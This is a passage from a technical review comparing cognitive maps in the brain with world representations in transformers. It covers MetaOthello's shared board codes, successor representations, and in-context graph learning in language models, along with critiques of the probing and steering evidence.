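Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested whether ordinary transformers separate contexts without any such design. They trained networks with the same architecture as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games, with 20 million games of each. Nothing in the input names the game. They paired standard Othello with each of three variants:

| Variant | Difference from standard Othello |
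|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | only the two outermost trapped discs in a line change colour |
| DelFlank | the starting position is more spread out, a move must be next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | the rules are the same, but the 64 tokens stand for different squares |

All the networks predicted moves almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the ideal prediction. Training on two games lowered performance by only about half a percentage point.

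The team trained linear probes to read the board in each game. The probes' vectors for the same square had a similarity of about 0.95 between standard Othello and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 between standard Othello and DelFlank. When the researchers edited the network's representation of the board in one game using the other game's vectors, the predictions changed almost as reliably as with that game's own vectors. They conclude that the network uses a shared code for the board. The test is somewhat lenient because they edited all eight layers at once, and a vector with a similarity of 0.67 still points mostly in the right direction.

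### One rotation between two codes

Iago gave the most striking result. The similarity between its board vectors and those for standard Othello was about 0.03, no higher than for random vectors. Rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98.

For example, suppose one code represents east as (1, 0) and north as (0, 1), while another represents east as (0, 1) and north as (−1, 0). The two vectors for east are at right angles, so their similarity is 0, and the same is true for north. But a quarter turn maps the first code exactly onto the second. A rotation preserves the angles within a code, so it can map one code exactly onto another only if the two have the same internal relations.

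A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even unrelated sets of vectors fairly close together. Random vectors had a similarity of 0.68 after rotation, so that is the baseline for the 0.98.

Chawla and colleagues also gave the network moves from standard Othello, applied a single rotation to its activations at one layer, and checked whether it then predicted the corresponding moves in Iago. Its predictions were almost perfect when they applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, much worse than guessing. At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on, because no layers remained to process the rotated activations.

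### How the network chooses between rules

Standard Othello and NoMidFlip are often hard to tell apart, because the same list of moves can be legal in both but lead to different boards. The best prediction then averages the predictions for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose the moves so far make standard Othello 60% likely, with 10 legal moves, and NoMidFlip 40% likely, with 8. A move legal in both games should get a probability of 0.6/10 + 0.4/8 = 11%. A move legal only in standard Othello should get 6%, and a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get 5%.

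The network's codes for the two games differed most for the squares whose contents were most likely to differ. In layer 8, that likelihood accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the codes differed, compared with 35% in layer 5. The codes for empty squares were nearly identical, since the same squares are occupied in both games.

Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of game to a small circuit. The component of layer 4 that processes each token separately detects the squares on which the games differ. One attention head in layer 5 passes this information on, and another component of layer 5 processes it further. To test the circuit, the team considered only moves legal in one game but not the other, and measured the share of their total probability that went to moves legal in standard Othello. The share was 48% without an edit, 68% when they steered the circuit towards standard Othello,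 and 1% when they steered it towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

When the team disabled the circuit, the network still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%, a failure rare enough that an ordinary accuracy score could easily miss it.

### Early commitment

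DelFlank's rules differ so much from standard Othello's that a few moves are usually enough to tell which game is being played. The team expected that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in standard Othello after five moves and only about 19 after ten. The network was therefore trained on almost no games that stayed ambiguous for long.

On such games, probes in layer 5 decoded the standard Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. By that layer, the network was apparently processing the game as standard Othello and no longer represented the DelFlank board accurately. Steering it towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the accuracy for that board to 77% and made the network favour DelFlank moves. Steering in layer 5, which worked for NoMidFlip, had essentially no effect on its moves, seemingly because the network had already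 selected between the two games.

### How far the comparison with remapping holds

Reading these results as remapping is an inference, because Chawla and colleagues do not compare their networks with place cells. The networks do have separate codes where the games conflict, and the steering experiments show that the code for the game affects the moves. This causal evidence is more precise than that from the animal studies, where researchers have not been able to switch one context signal without changing the rest of the brain.

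The comparison with hidden state inference also works well. From layer 5 onwards, probes could read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy, and the team calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, as Sanders and colleagues do. But partial remapping in their model reflects uncertainty about the environment, whereas the difference between the network's codes for a square reflects how often that square differs between the two games.

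The return of an old code is no evidence here, because the network's weights are fixed after training and it starts every game afresh. The same moves therefore always produce the same activations. A rat that recovers its old place fields must have kept them in memory while it was elsewhere. A comparable test would be to switch games partway through a sequence, then switch back and check whether the first game's code returns.

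It is also unclear how well the relations survive. Iago seems to combine the global remapping of place cells with the preserved relations of grid cells, but the rotation may be easier to achieve than it seems. If each square's vectors are roughly at right angles to every other square's, the angles will match however the squares are paired. A rotation could then match A4 in one game with G7 in the other almost as well as with A4. Fitting the rotation to deliberately mismatched squares would show how much of the 0.98 depends on the layout of the board.

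The same grid cells also keep their relations to one another across environments, so the brain can reuse one mechanism for updating position. In the network, the raw similarity of 0.03 suggests that weights suited to reading one game's board would recover little of the other's. The network may have learned the rules for capturing discs separately for each game. Researchers could test this by disabling the components that update the board in standard Othello and checking whether performance on Iago drops as much.

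The team trained each network only once and tested only pairs of games in equal proportions. The networks had also seen every game in training. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine can use a known structure in an environment whose contents it has never seen, whereas these networks had 20 million games to learn Iago's tokens. A test with a new scrambling, shown through a few example games in the prompt, would be closer to putting a rat in a new room.

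## Successor structure

A successor representation describes each place by where the animal usually goes from there, so it depends on the animal's habits as well as on the layout. Dayan (1993) introduced the idea for machine learning in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that a program should treat two states as similar to the extent that their successors are similar.

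Let T(s, s′) be the probability that an agent in state s moves next to state s′, given its usual way of choosing moves (its *policy*). Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, and so on. The successor representation adds these up, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the present visit. Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent starting at s, after discounting. If r lists the reward at each state, the long-run value of every state is

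V = Mr

*Reward Bases* shows that the successor representation's formula for value only rearranges the usual definition, r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, as (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r.

Suppose an agent moves along a line of four places, A, B, C and D, always to the right, and stays at D once it arrives. With γ = 0.5, M is as follows:

| Starting from | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
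| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent at A reaches D on the third step and stays there, so the entry for D is 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.25. If each step at D earns a reward of 8, the value of A is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the reward moves to B, the value of A becomes 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the agent can work this out without walking the line again.

Now suppose the reward is back at D and a direct step opens from A to D. An agent that takes it arrives after one step, so the correct row for A is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the true value is 8. The stored row still gives 2. The usual learning rule, *temporal-difference learning*, corrects a row a little each time the agent leaves that state:

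new row A = old row A + η × (1 for A itself + γ × row D − old row A)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, the first trip raises the value of A only from 2 to 2.6, and the value reaches 7 after about 17 trips. A place that leads to A would take longer, because its row improves only when the agent leaves that place again.

### Between a table and a map

| What the agent stores | After the reward moves | After a new step opens |
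|---|---|---|
| the value of each state | relearn the values | relearn the values |
| successor representation | multiply once | relearn the affected rows |
| one-step transitions and rewards | search again | add the step, then search |

Researchers call the kind of learning in the top row *model-free* and the kind in the bottom row *model-based*. The bottom row corresponds to the graph of the town with 16 corners. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) describes the successor representation as "a middle ground" between model-free and model-based learning.

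It is not quite as flexible after a change of reward as the table suggests. M gives the values for the agent's old policy, and a new reward may require a different one. If the reward moves to A, for example, M gives C a value of 0, because an agent that always moves right never goes back. This value is wrong if the agent could turn round. Whittington and McCaffary consider this dependence on policy a prominent problem, and a worse one when obstacles appear. They describe a later model that starts from default behaviour instead and can approximate the best new policy when rewards change.

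How map-like M is therefore depends on the agent's habits of movement. If M comes from a random walk through two-way streets, an agent can reach any goal by always moving to the neighbouring place with the highest entry for that goal. It cannot get stuck, because some neighbour always has a higher entry than the current place. The agent may never have taken the resulting route before, though it isn't always the shortest. If M comes from a single habitual route, as on the line above, many of its entries are zero and give no guidance.

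### Place fields and habitual paths

Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that the hippocampus encodes the successor matrix M. On their account, each place cell represents a place the animal may visit and fires in proportion to the expected discounted number of future visits to that place. The activity of all the cells at one moment corresponds to a row of M, and one cell's place field corresponds to a column.

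The column for C on the line is 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0. A cell for C would fire increasingly as the animal approached from A and would be silent at D, so its place field would stretch backwards along the line. Recordings from rats that repeatedly ran one way along a track show this kind of skew. Two rival models in the paper cannot produce this skew, because firing depends on straight-line distance from the centre of the field in one model and on path length in the other.

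The skew is better evidence for the theory than barrier effects are. Place fields tend to stop at walls, as M predicts, but the path-length model predicts that too. In an open room with random movement, all three models give roughly round fields.

The theory also fits some results in humans. In one experiment, people watched sequences of images that followed a random walk on a graph with three tightly connected communities. Their hippocampal activity was more similar for two images from the same community. In another, people moved around a virtual city where they could teleport between certain places. Objects that were close in either distance or travel time produced more similar activity.

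Rats that swam round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform had more place fields near the platform, as the theory predicts. It also predicts larger fields there, but the fields were about the same size as elsewhere.

Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that grid cells encode the *eigenvectors* of M, the patterns across places that M only scales up or down. In simulated rooms, many of these patterns look like grids. In a trapezoidal room, the two sides of the patterns become less alike, as they do in real grid patterns. In rectangular rooms, however, the simulated patterns can have different spacing along the two walls, while real grids usually have the same spacing in all directions.

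*Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, explains that, for a random walk, M has essentially the same eigenvectors as the graph Laplacian, a standard matrix that describes only which places are connected. We would therefore expect many codes that reflect connections to have grid-like eigenvectors, whether or not they predict anything.

Codes based on successors can also imitate other signs of a map. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* reproduces the second field that boundary vector cells gain beside a new wall, using a successor model with no cells designed to measure distance from walls. However, the model starts from place cells, a few of which already gain a second field at the wall.

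### People and rats when rewards or routes change

If people rely on successor representations, they should adjust more easily to new rewards than to new connections. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that tested this. Participants learned two chains of images. Image 1 led to 3 and then to 5, worth $10, while image 2 led to 4 and then to 6, worth $1. They then saw only the later parts of the chains, starting from 3 or 4. The two rewards had swapped in one condition, and the connections had swapped in the other, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5.

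Either change made image 2 the better starting point, but participants had not seen images 1 or 2 since the change. A learner with only stored values would still prefer image 1 after either change, and a learner with a full model would switch to image 2 after either. A learner with only a successor representation would switch after the change in rewards but not after the change in connections.

The 58 participants changed their preferences in both conditions, but more after the change in rewards. They took longer to answer after the change in connections. A mixture of a successor representation and a full model fitted their answers best.

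People might instead have a full model but learn rewards faster than connections. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections. Momennejad and colleagues had addressed this possibility in a second experiment, where a large new reward changed the best choice halfway along a route. The connections stayed the same, but predictions about where the starting point would lead were out of date. People did about as badly as they did after a change in connections, which slow learning of connections would not explain.

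*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger navigation test, in a maze built from a 10×10 grid of removable sections. Nine rats explored the real maze and 18 people explored a virtual version. The goal was hidden and never moved, but the layout changed every ten trials, for a total of 25 layouts. The researchers compared the routes with those of three simulated learners. The successor learner best accounted for the choices on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials.

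The model-based learner reached the goal more often than the other two simulated learners, and its overall success rate was closest to people's, so someone comparing only success rates would have reached a different conclusion. People's routes resembled the model-based learner's in the first five trials on a new layout and the successor learner's in the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people switch to the successor learner's method, which takes less computation, once they are doing well enough.

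Every new layout changed the connections, which is the kind of change a successor representation handles worst. Both species nevertheless reached the goal on the first trial of many new layouts, so they probably had something more than a slowly learned M. The comparison also left out a learner that heads straight for a remembered goal and goes around obstacles as it meets them. Such a learner was a reasonable candidate because the goal never moved and one black wall always marked the direction.

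The brain may update its predictions without the animal making new trips. During rest, place cells sometimes fire in sequences that match earlier or possible routes, which neuroscientists call *replay*. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* examined recordings from a four-room maze whose doors locked halfway through the experiment, and found that new place fields appeared after replay at a recently locked door. If replay updates predictions in this way, an animal that stores successors could still pass a test with new connections.

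### Llama on a graph with three communities

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B on the graph from the human experiment. The graph has 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each node has four neighbours, and each community connects to the other two through two *bottleneck* nodes. The prompt was a random walk on the graph, written as a list of everyday words that each stood for a node. The team assigned words to nodes at random in each of 20 runs.

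Llama predicted the next word correctly 24.3% of the time. The best possible score is 25%, because the walk is equally likely to go to any of four neighbours. The team plotted Llama's activations for each node and found that the three communities became more distinct from layer to layer. From about the 20th of 80 layers, a linear classifier could identify the bottleneck nodes, even in runs whose words were not in its training data.

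To compare Llama with M, the team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. For each node, they looked for the feature that correlated best with that node's column of M or of the one-step table T.

| What the team compared with Llama's features | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation, M | 0.62 |
| One-step transition table, T | 0.49 |
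| Error signal for learning M | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next step, according to T | 0.18 |

Switching off the feature in layer 64 that best matched the error signal reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and made the communities less distinct in the next layer. The paper concludes that Llama represents the graph much as a successor representation does and learns it by temporal-difference learning.

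A transformer could do this in principle. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs weights and proves that a transformer with those weights carries out steps of temporal-difference learning as it reads its input. The proof does not show that ordinary training leads a language model to such weights.

The correlations have a simpler possible explanation, which Demircan and colleagues do not discuss. Unlike T, M counts the present visit, so a feature that merely marked the current node would correlate with M but not with T. On this graph, with the discount of 0.99 that the team lists for its learning models, such a feature would correlate at about 0.59 with the matching column of a fully learned M and −0.16 with the column of T. The error signal for M contains the same marker. The figure of 0.59 is close to the reported 0.62,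 but it is only a rough guide because the team's estimates of M were still changing during each prompt.

The team also compared the overall pattern of similarities between states, and M again did better than T. Plain markers are less likely to explain that result. Repeating the feature comparison with M − I, which leaves out the current visit, would remove most of the problem.

The lesion shows that the feature contributes to predicting the next word, but the team did not test predictions further ahead, so the result does not establish that Llama uses expectations about later words. For two tasks with rewards, they report control lesions in which switching off unrelated features had little effect, but they report no such control for this task.

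### What next-token training makes likely anyway

A network that predicts the next word well should separate the three communities. Two nodes in the same community share three of their four neighbours if neither is a bottleneck, while nodes in different communities share at most one. Llama has to give similar predictions after nodes with similar neighbours, and the easiest way to do that is to have similar activations for them. A map of the communities could therefore appear without any long-range prediction.

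Training on sequences also favours codes that represent more than the next step. Suppose a source produces tokens while moving between hidden states, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, it is three numbers that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses belief states to derive, from the source alone, what geometry to expect inside a network that predicts the source's tokens.

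Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers develop this geometry. A linear probe could recover the belief state from their activations, even when different beliefs led to the same prediction for the next token. Related theory and experiments extend the result to other kinds of networks and sources.

This is a problem for anyone who uses a linear probe to look for successor structure. If b is the belief state, the expected discounted visits are

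bM

which is a weighted sum of the beliefs. On the line from A to D, for example, an observer who thinks A and B equally likely has b = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and bM = (0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.375). A probe could learn M as its own weights and calculate this from any network that encodes b linearly. It would succeed even if the network had only a separate label for each state and no information about which state follows which. As with coordinates, testing the probe on states left out of its training would help.

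### Position and time in grid walkers

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tested small networks on a world simple enough that every prediction can be calculated exactly. A walker makes 20 moves on a square grid and must finish at a set place. In one version it returns to its starting point, in another it finishes at one of two places, and in a third it also has to avoid obstacles. The network reads up to eight moves and predicts the next one at each step.

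The best prediction of the next move depends only on the walker's position and the number of moves left. For example, if a walker has to return to its start and is four squares east of it with 12 moves left, it goes west with probability 44%, north or south with 22% each, and east with 11%. With only four moves left, it would have to go west every time.

The transformers had one or two layers and predicted about as well as possible. Their first attention layer gave nearly equal weight to every earlier move. Opposite moves had opposite codes, so the average of the codes gave the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves so far. For example, after the moves east, east, north and west, the average is a quarter of a square east and a quarter of a square north. Codes for the order of the tokens supplied the number of moves.

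These two coordinates and the logarithm of the time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at this stage. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the activations contain little else. Later layers then converted the coordinates into probabilities for the next move.

Activations just after attention were nearly the same whatever the walker had to do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, well-trained networks from different versions of the task scored 0.95 to 0.97. A one-layer network trained with obstacles matched the others less closely, scoring at least 0.72. Its match with a network trained without obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43 after the next component.

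This looks more like a set of coordinates than a successor representation, although the study doesn't make that comparison. Obstacles and goals change where a walker is likely to go, so they would change M, but they hardly changed the coordinates in the well-trained networks. Their effects appeared only in the later layers, as the networks computed their predictions.

The version with obstacles also had three positions from which the walker could move only north or south, with the same probabilities at all three. Their longer-term futures differed because one was the finishing place. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next move could have merged the three, but the coordinates distinguished them. The study attributes this to how easily attention can average the moves, which produces the position whether or not predicting the next move requires it.

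The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks. These predicted equally well, and probes could read position and time from them too, but the coordinates accounted for only part of their activity and did not form a separate stage. So a network can predict well without a clear map-like layer, and the absence of one does not show that the network fails to encode the walker's position.

The position in these transformers would not count as *learned* in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, for the same reason as in the town with 16 corners. The study also did not test the networks on changed data, such as longer walks or new obstacles.

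### Which change would separate successors from neighbours

A code that makes neighbouring places similar can look very much like a successor representation. Three kinds of change could help tell them apart, but they are not equally useful:

| Change | Code based on neighbours | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|
| The reward moves, but habits stay the same | stays the same | stays the same |
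| A connection opens or closes | changes | changes |
| Habits change, but connections stay the same | stays the same | changes |

Only a change of policy gives clearly different predictions for the code itself. The best change would be to reverse the direction of travel, because each pair of neighbours would still appear together as often as before. Suppose a bus always goes clockwise round a ring of six stops, and γ is 0.5. The entry in M from stop 1 to stop 2 is about 0.51, while the entry from stop 2 to stop 1 is about 0.03, because the bus has to go nearly all the way round. If the bus starts going anticlockwise, the two numbers swap, even though stops 1 and 2 are still neighbours.

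Demircan and colleagues' random walk could not reveal this difference because it was equally likely to cross each connection in either direction, so a node's likely successors were also its likely predecessors. If Llama simply mixed the last few words into its activations for the current one, the result would resemble M on this graph. On the one-way ring, mixing in earlier words would make the activations at stop 2 contain stop 1, whereas a successor representation would make them contain stop 3.

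A one-way ring would still not distinguish M from the one-step table T, because T also has a direction. Distinguishing them requires a graph in which places with different next steps later lead to the same place. If A leads to B and then D, while C leads to E and then D, the rows for A and C share no nonzero entries in T, but both have a nonzero entry for D in M. If a network's activations for A and C are more alike when the two paths meet at D than when they lead to different places, that would be evidence that the network represents places more than one step ahead.

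Changes in rewards and connections are more useful for finding out what a network can do with its code. Momennejad and colleagues' design would transfer easily to a prompt. A language model would first read two complete chains with their rewards, then read only the later parts with either the rewards or the connections swapped, and finally choose between the two starting points. Demircan and colleagues changed rewards and connections partway through one of their other tasks, but every episode began at the first choice, so Llama could see complete examples of the new routes.

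Llama could pass both tests without storing a map, by tracing the new connections in the prompt when it has to choose. Passing after a change in rewards but failing after a change in connections would be much better evidence of stored successors than any of the correlations, provided Llama could also report the new connections correctly when asked.

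## Maps that language models form from a prompt

Most of the networks described so far learned their maps from thousands or millions of training examples. A language model that reads about an unfamiliar graph has to learn the layout from the prompt alone, more like a rat in a new maze. Llama's successor-like codes formed this way, but the model only had to predict the next word of the walk, and a cognitive map should also help with other tasks.

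### Graph tracing

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task that most of this research uses. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a hidden 4×4 grid. The prompt was a random walk on the grid, written as a list of the words visited, and the model had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough prompt, the 16 words formed a recognisable grid.

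Two measures put a number on this. *Dirichlet energy* is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the total for all pairs of words:

energy = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² / Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Their second measure, *distance correlation*, also takes account of words that are far apart:

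distance correlation = Corr(‖h(i) − h(j)‖, steps between i and j)

Suppose four words lie on a line in the order A, B, C, D, and a model represents each with a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is 3/20 = 0.15 and the distance correlation is 1. If they are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the energy rises to 14/20 = 0.70 and the correlation falls to −0.2.

As the prompt grew longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before Llama's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this lets it predict well. But when they put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Llama nevertheless learned to follow the scrambled order.

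The team also tried to move the prompt's last word to another word's location on the grid by editing its activations along the main directions to match the other word's. Llama's top prediction was a neighbour of the new location 57% of the time when they edited two directions and 68% when they edited three, compared with 17% with no edit and 16% with a random one. The directions therefore affect the predictions, although the team calls the method rudimentary.

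### Copying as a simpler explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that Llama doesn't need the grid to do this task. An *induction circuit* is a pair of attention mechanisms that copy earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" must be its neighbour, so copying always gives a legal move, and the circuit in effect uses the prompt as a lookup table of steps.

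The circuit has two parts. *Previous-token heads* add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. *Induction heads* then find what came after earlier occurrences of the current word. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, and switching off the 32 that behaved most like induction heads cut accuracy on the 4×4 grid from about 90% to 40%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads cut it to about 30%, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%.

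The grid picture still appeared without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that the picture is a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it, which is always its neighbour on the grid. In a simulation, giving each word a random vector and then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce a grid.

A ring of words shows why this works. Suppose the words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, so every pair has a similarity of 0. Adding half of each neighbour's vector to each word's vector raises the similarity to 0.67 for neighbours and 0.17 for words two steps apart, and leaves it at 0 for words farther apart. The words now seem to form a ring, although each word's new vector was calculated only from its own vector and those of its two neighbours.

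This weakens the inference from a low Dirichlet energy to a map. It is also compatible with the edits that moved words, because an activation that resembles another word's might lead the induction heads to copy what followed that word. But mixing doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since the previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think that Llama both copies from the prompt and infers the structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in the activations, in perpendicular directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend.

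They also inserted activations for the last word of a prompt about a grid into a prompt about a ring. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours, including pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. They count those pairs as evidence that Llama does more than copy. However, the pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt that supplied the activations, and by a late layer those activations may already contain a prediction copied from it.

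Adding a single "grid minus ring" direction is a better test, because the direction came from other prompts. It recovered 45% of the difference between the two preferences, while random directions had almost no effect. It had much less effect on pairs that the prompt had not shown, which suggests that much of the effect comes from copying.

### Inert and flexibly deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use these representations for other tasks. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and *inert* if it does not, even if a probe can read it. The same representation can therefore be deployable for continuing a walk but inert for answering a question about that walk. A representation would fail Shea's exploitation condition for any task for which it is inert. It is *flexibly deployable*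 if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

Their first test added only a short delay. In one version, the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens came before the reply. They tested four models with downloadable weights, OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, on lines and grids of 16 and 25 words. The models predicted valid next words reliably in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer walks. By both measures, the layout was at least as clear in the activations in the second version as in the first.

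The copying account, which Lepori and colleagues do not discuss, would predict this failure. An induction circuit looks up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. After the delay, the current token is a formatting mark instead of the last word of the walk, so the circuit finds nothing useful.

### The "two steps down" task

The second test asked for something that the walk had not shown. After the walk came several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The prompt never stated the rule or the layout. A prompt from Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, illustrates the same task with "two steps right". Its walk of 48 words fits this grid:

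| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |

The examples include lime → fig and prune → tomato, and the question is where "pear" leads. The answer is "cucumber", but "pear" appears in the walk only next to "lemon", and the shortest chain of observed steps from "pear" to "cucumber" has six moves. The model therefore cannot get the answer directly from a list of observed steps and has to work out that pear, berry and cucumber lie in a row.

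The four models did badly on most versions of the task. Their best results included about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. Even this is not clearly better than guessing, since for one-step rules a model that picked any observed neighbour would be right 33% of the time.

For two-step rules on this grid, guessing by elimination would do as well, although Lepori and colleagues do not calculate this. Each of the 16 words appears in exactly one of the eight possible pairs, so six examples and the question rule out 13 words, and a guess among the other three is right a third of the time. In the prompt above, one of those three never appeared in the walk, so a guess between "plum" and "cucumber" would be right half the time.

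Lepori and colleagues then stated each word's coordinates in the prompt and kept the examples. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the 4×4 grid, so these models could learn the rule and apply it to a layout given as coordinates. When the prompt gave only the walk, the layout was present in the activations for the walk but less clear in the activations for the same words in the examples. The models did not seem to carry the layout over from the walk to the examples.

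### Steps that the prompt never showed

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, got a more positive result using a *latent grid*. The grid had 16 hidden places, each with four words of related meaning, such as four animals or four foods. At every step of a random walk, the prompt showed one of the current place's words, chosen at random. The team left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring places, then tested whether Gemma 2 27B would predict one after the other.

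The model gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places than to other words, even for steps left out of the prompt, though the difference was somewhat smaller than for steps the prompt included. Copying earlier word pairs exactly could not produce the higher scores for the omitted steps.

A looser kind of copying might explain the result. Two neighbouring places with four words each have 16 word pairs between them, and the prompt still showed some of them. If "dog" often follows "bread", a model that already knows which words are animals and which are foods could expect "cat" after "cheese". It would need to know that the two groups are linked, but not where they lie on a grid. Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each place would show whether the model can discover the groups from the walk alone.

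Both results can hold because the experiments tested different abilities. Gemma 2 only had to continue a walk, the same task that had formed the representation, and the missing step was between places whose link had already appeared in its input. Lepori's models had to combine two steps in a consistent direction, in a new part of the prompt. In Lepori's terms, the latent-grid result suggests that the representation is deployable but not that it is flexibly deployable. The evidence that it is deployable is not conclusive, because Hosseini and colleagues did not edit the activations.

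They also measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one word to the next, and the results suggest that models process the two kinds of prompt differently. In grid walks, the path of the activations became straighter as the prompt grew, and straighter paths went with better predictions. In prompts made of questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the path did not consistently straighten at the answers. A "two steps down" task switches from a grid walk to a question halfway through, which may be part of why models fail at it, though nobody has tested this directly.

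### Teaching a model to use the map

Lepori and colleagues considered whether the models were just failing to relate the examples to the walk. They put three completed walks with examples before the question, all with the same words in the same places, but the models still did poorly.

Matsutani and colleagues had more success when they gave the models up to 32 completed problems, each with a different arrangement of words. Accuracy on the two-step task rose for nine models from seven families, and it rose even when the completed problems used a different type of grid from the question.

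Adding completed problems to the prompt did not make the map clearer. A probe identified neighbouring words equally well with or without them, and the Dirichlet energy for the walk hardly changed. But with the added problems, the map was encoded along different directions in the activations, as with Iago and standard Othello. A probe trained on prompts with completed problems did not recover the map from prompts without them, although the words kept much the same positions relative to one another.

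The team then erased information about the grid from the activations for the words in the walk. As a control, they erased an equal amount of unrelated information. The grid information mattered more to the answer when the prompt included completed problems, so the models apparently used the map more. The activations for the words in the rule's examples, where Lepori's team had found the layout degraded, also came to reflect it better.

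Only part of the improvement comes from the map. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that models may also learn shortcuts such as elimination. Elimination would carry over to new words and, at least partly, to new types of grid, so the rise in accuracy does not rule it out. The erasure experiment is better evidence for a map. Prompts in which every remaining word was an equally plausible answer would remove most of the doubt.

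### Do different spatial tasks share a code?

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of spatial problem described in words in the prompt. In the first, models had to infer how two objects were related from a chain of statements such as "A is left of B". In the second, they had to track which way someone faced after a series of turns. In the third, they had to work out a final position after a list of moves, rotations and other operations. The models had to answer with a single token, without writing any reasoning.

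The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answered 49% of the English problems correctly in the first task, 28% in the second and 62% in the third. Linear probes accounted for up to 37% of the variation in relative position in the first task and 40% of the variation in final position in the third, but almost none of the variation in facing direction. Llama 3 8B answered at most 4% correctly in any task, far below chance, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required format. Probes still predicted positions from its activations about as well as from Qwen's.

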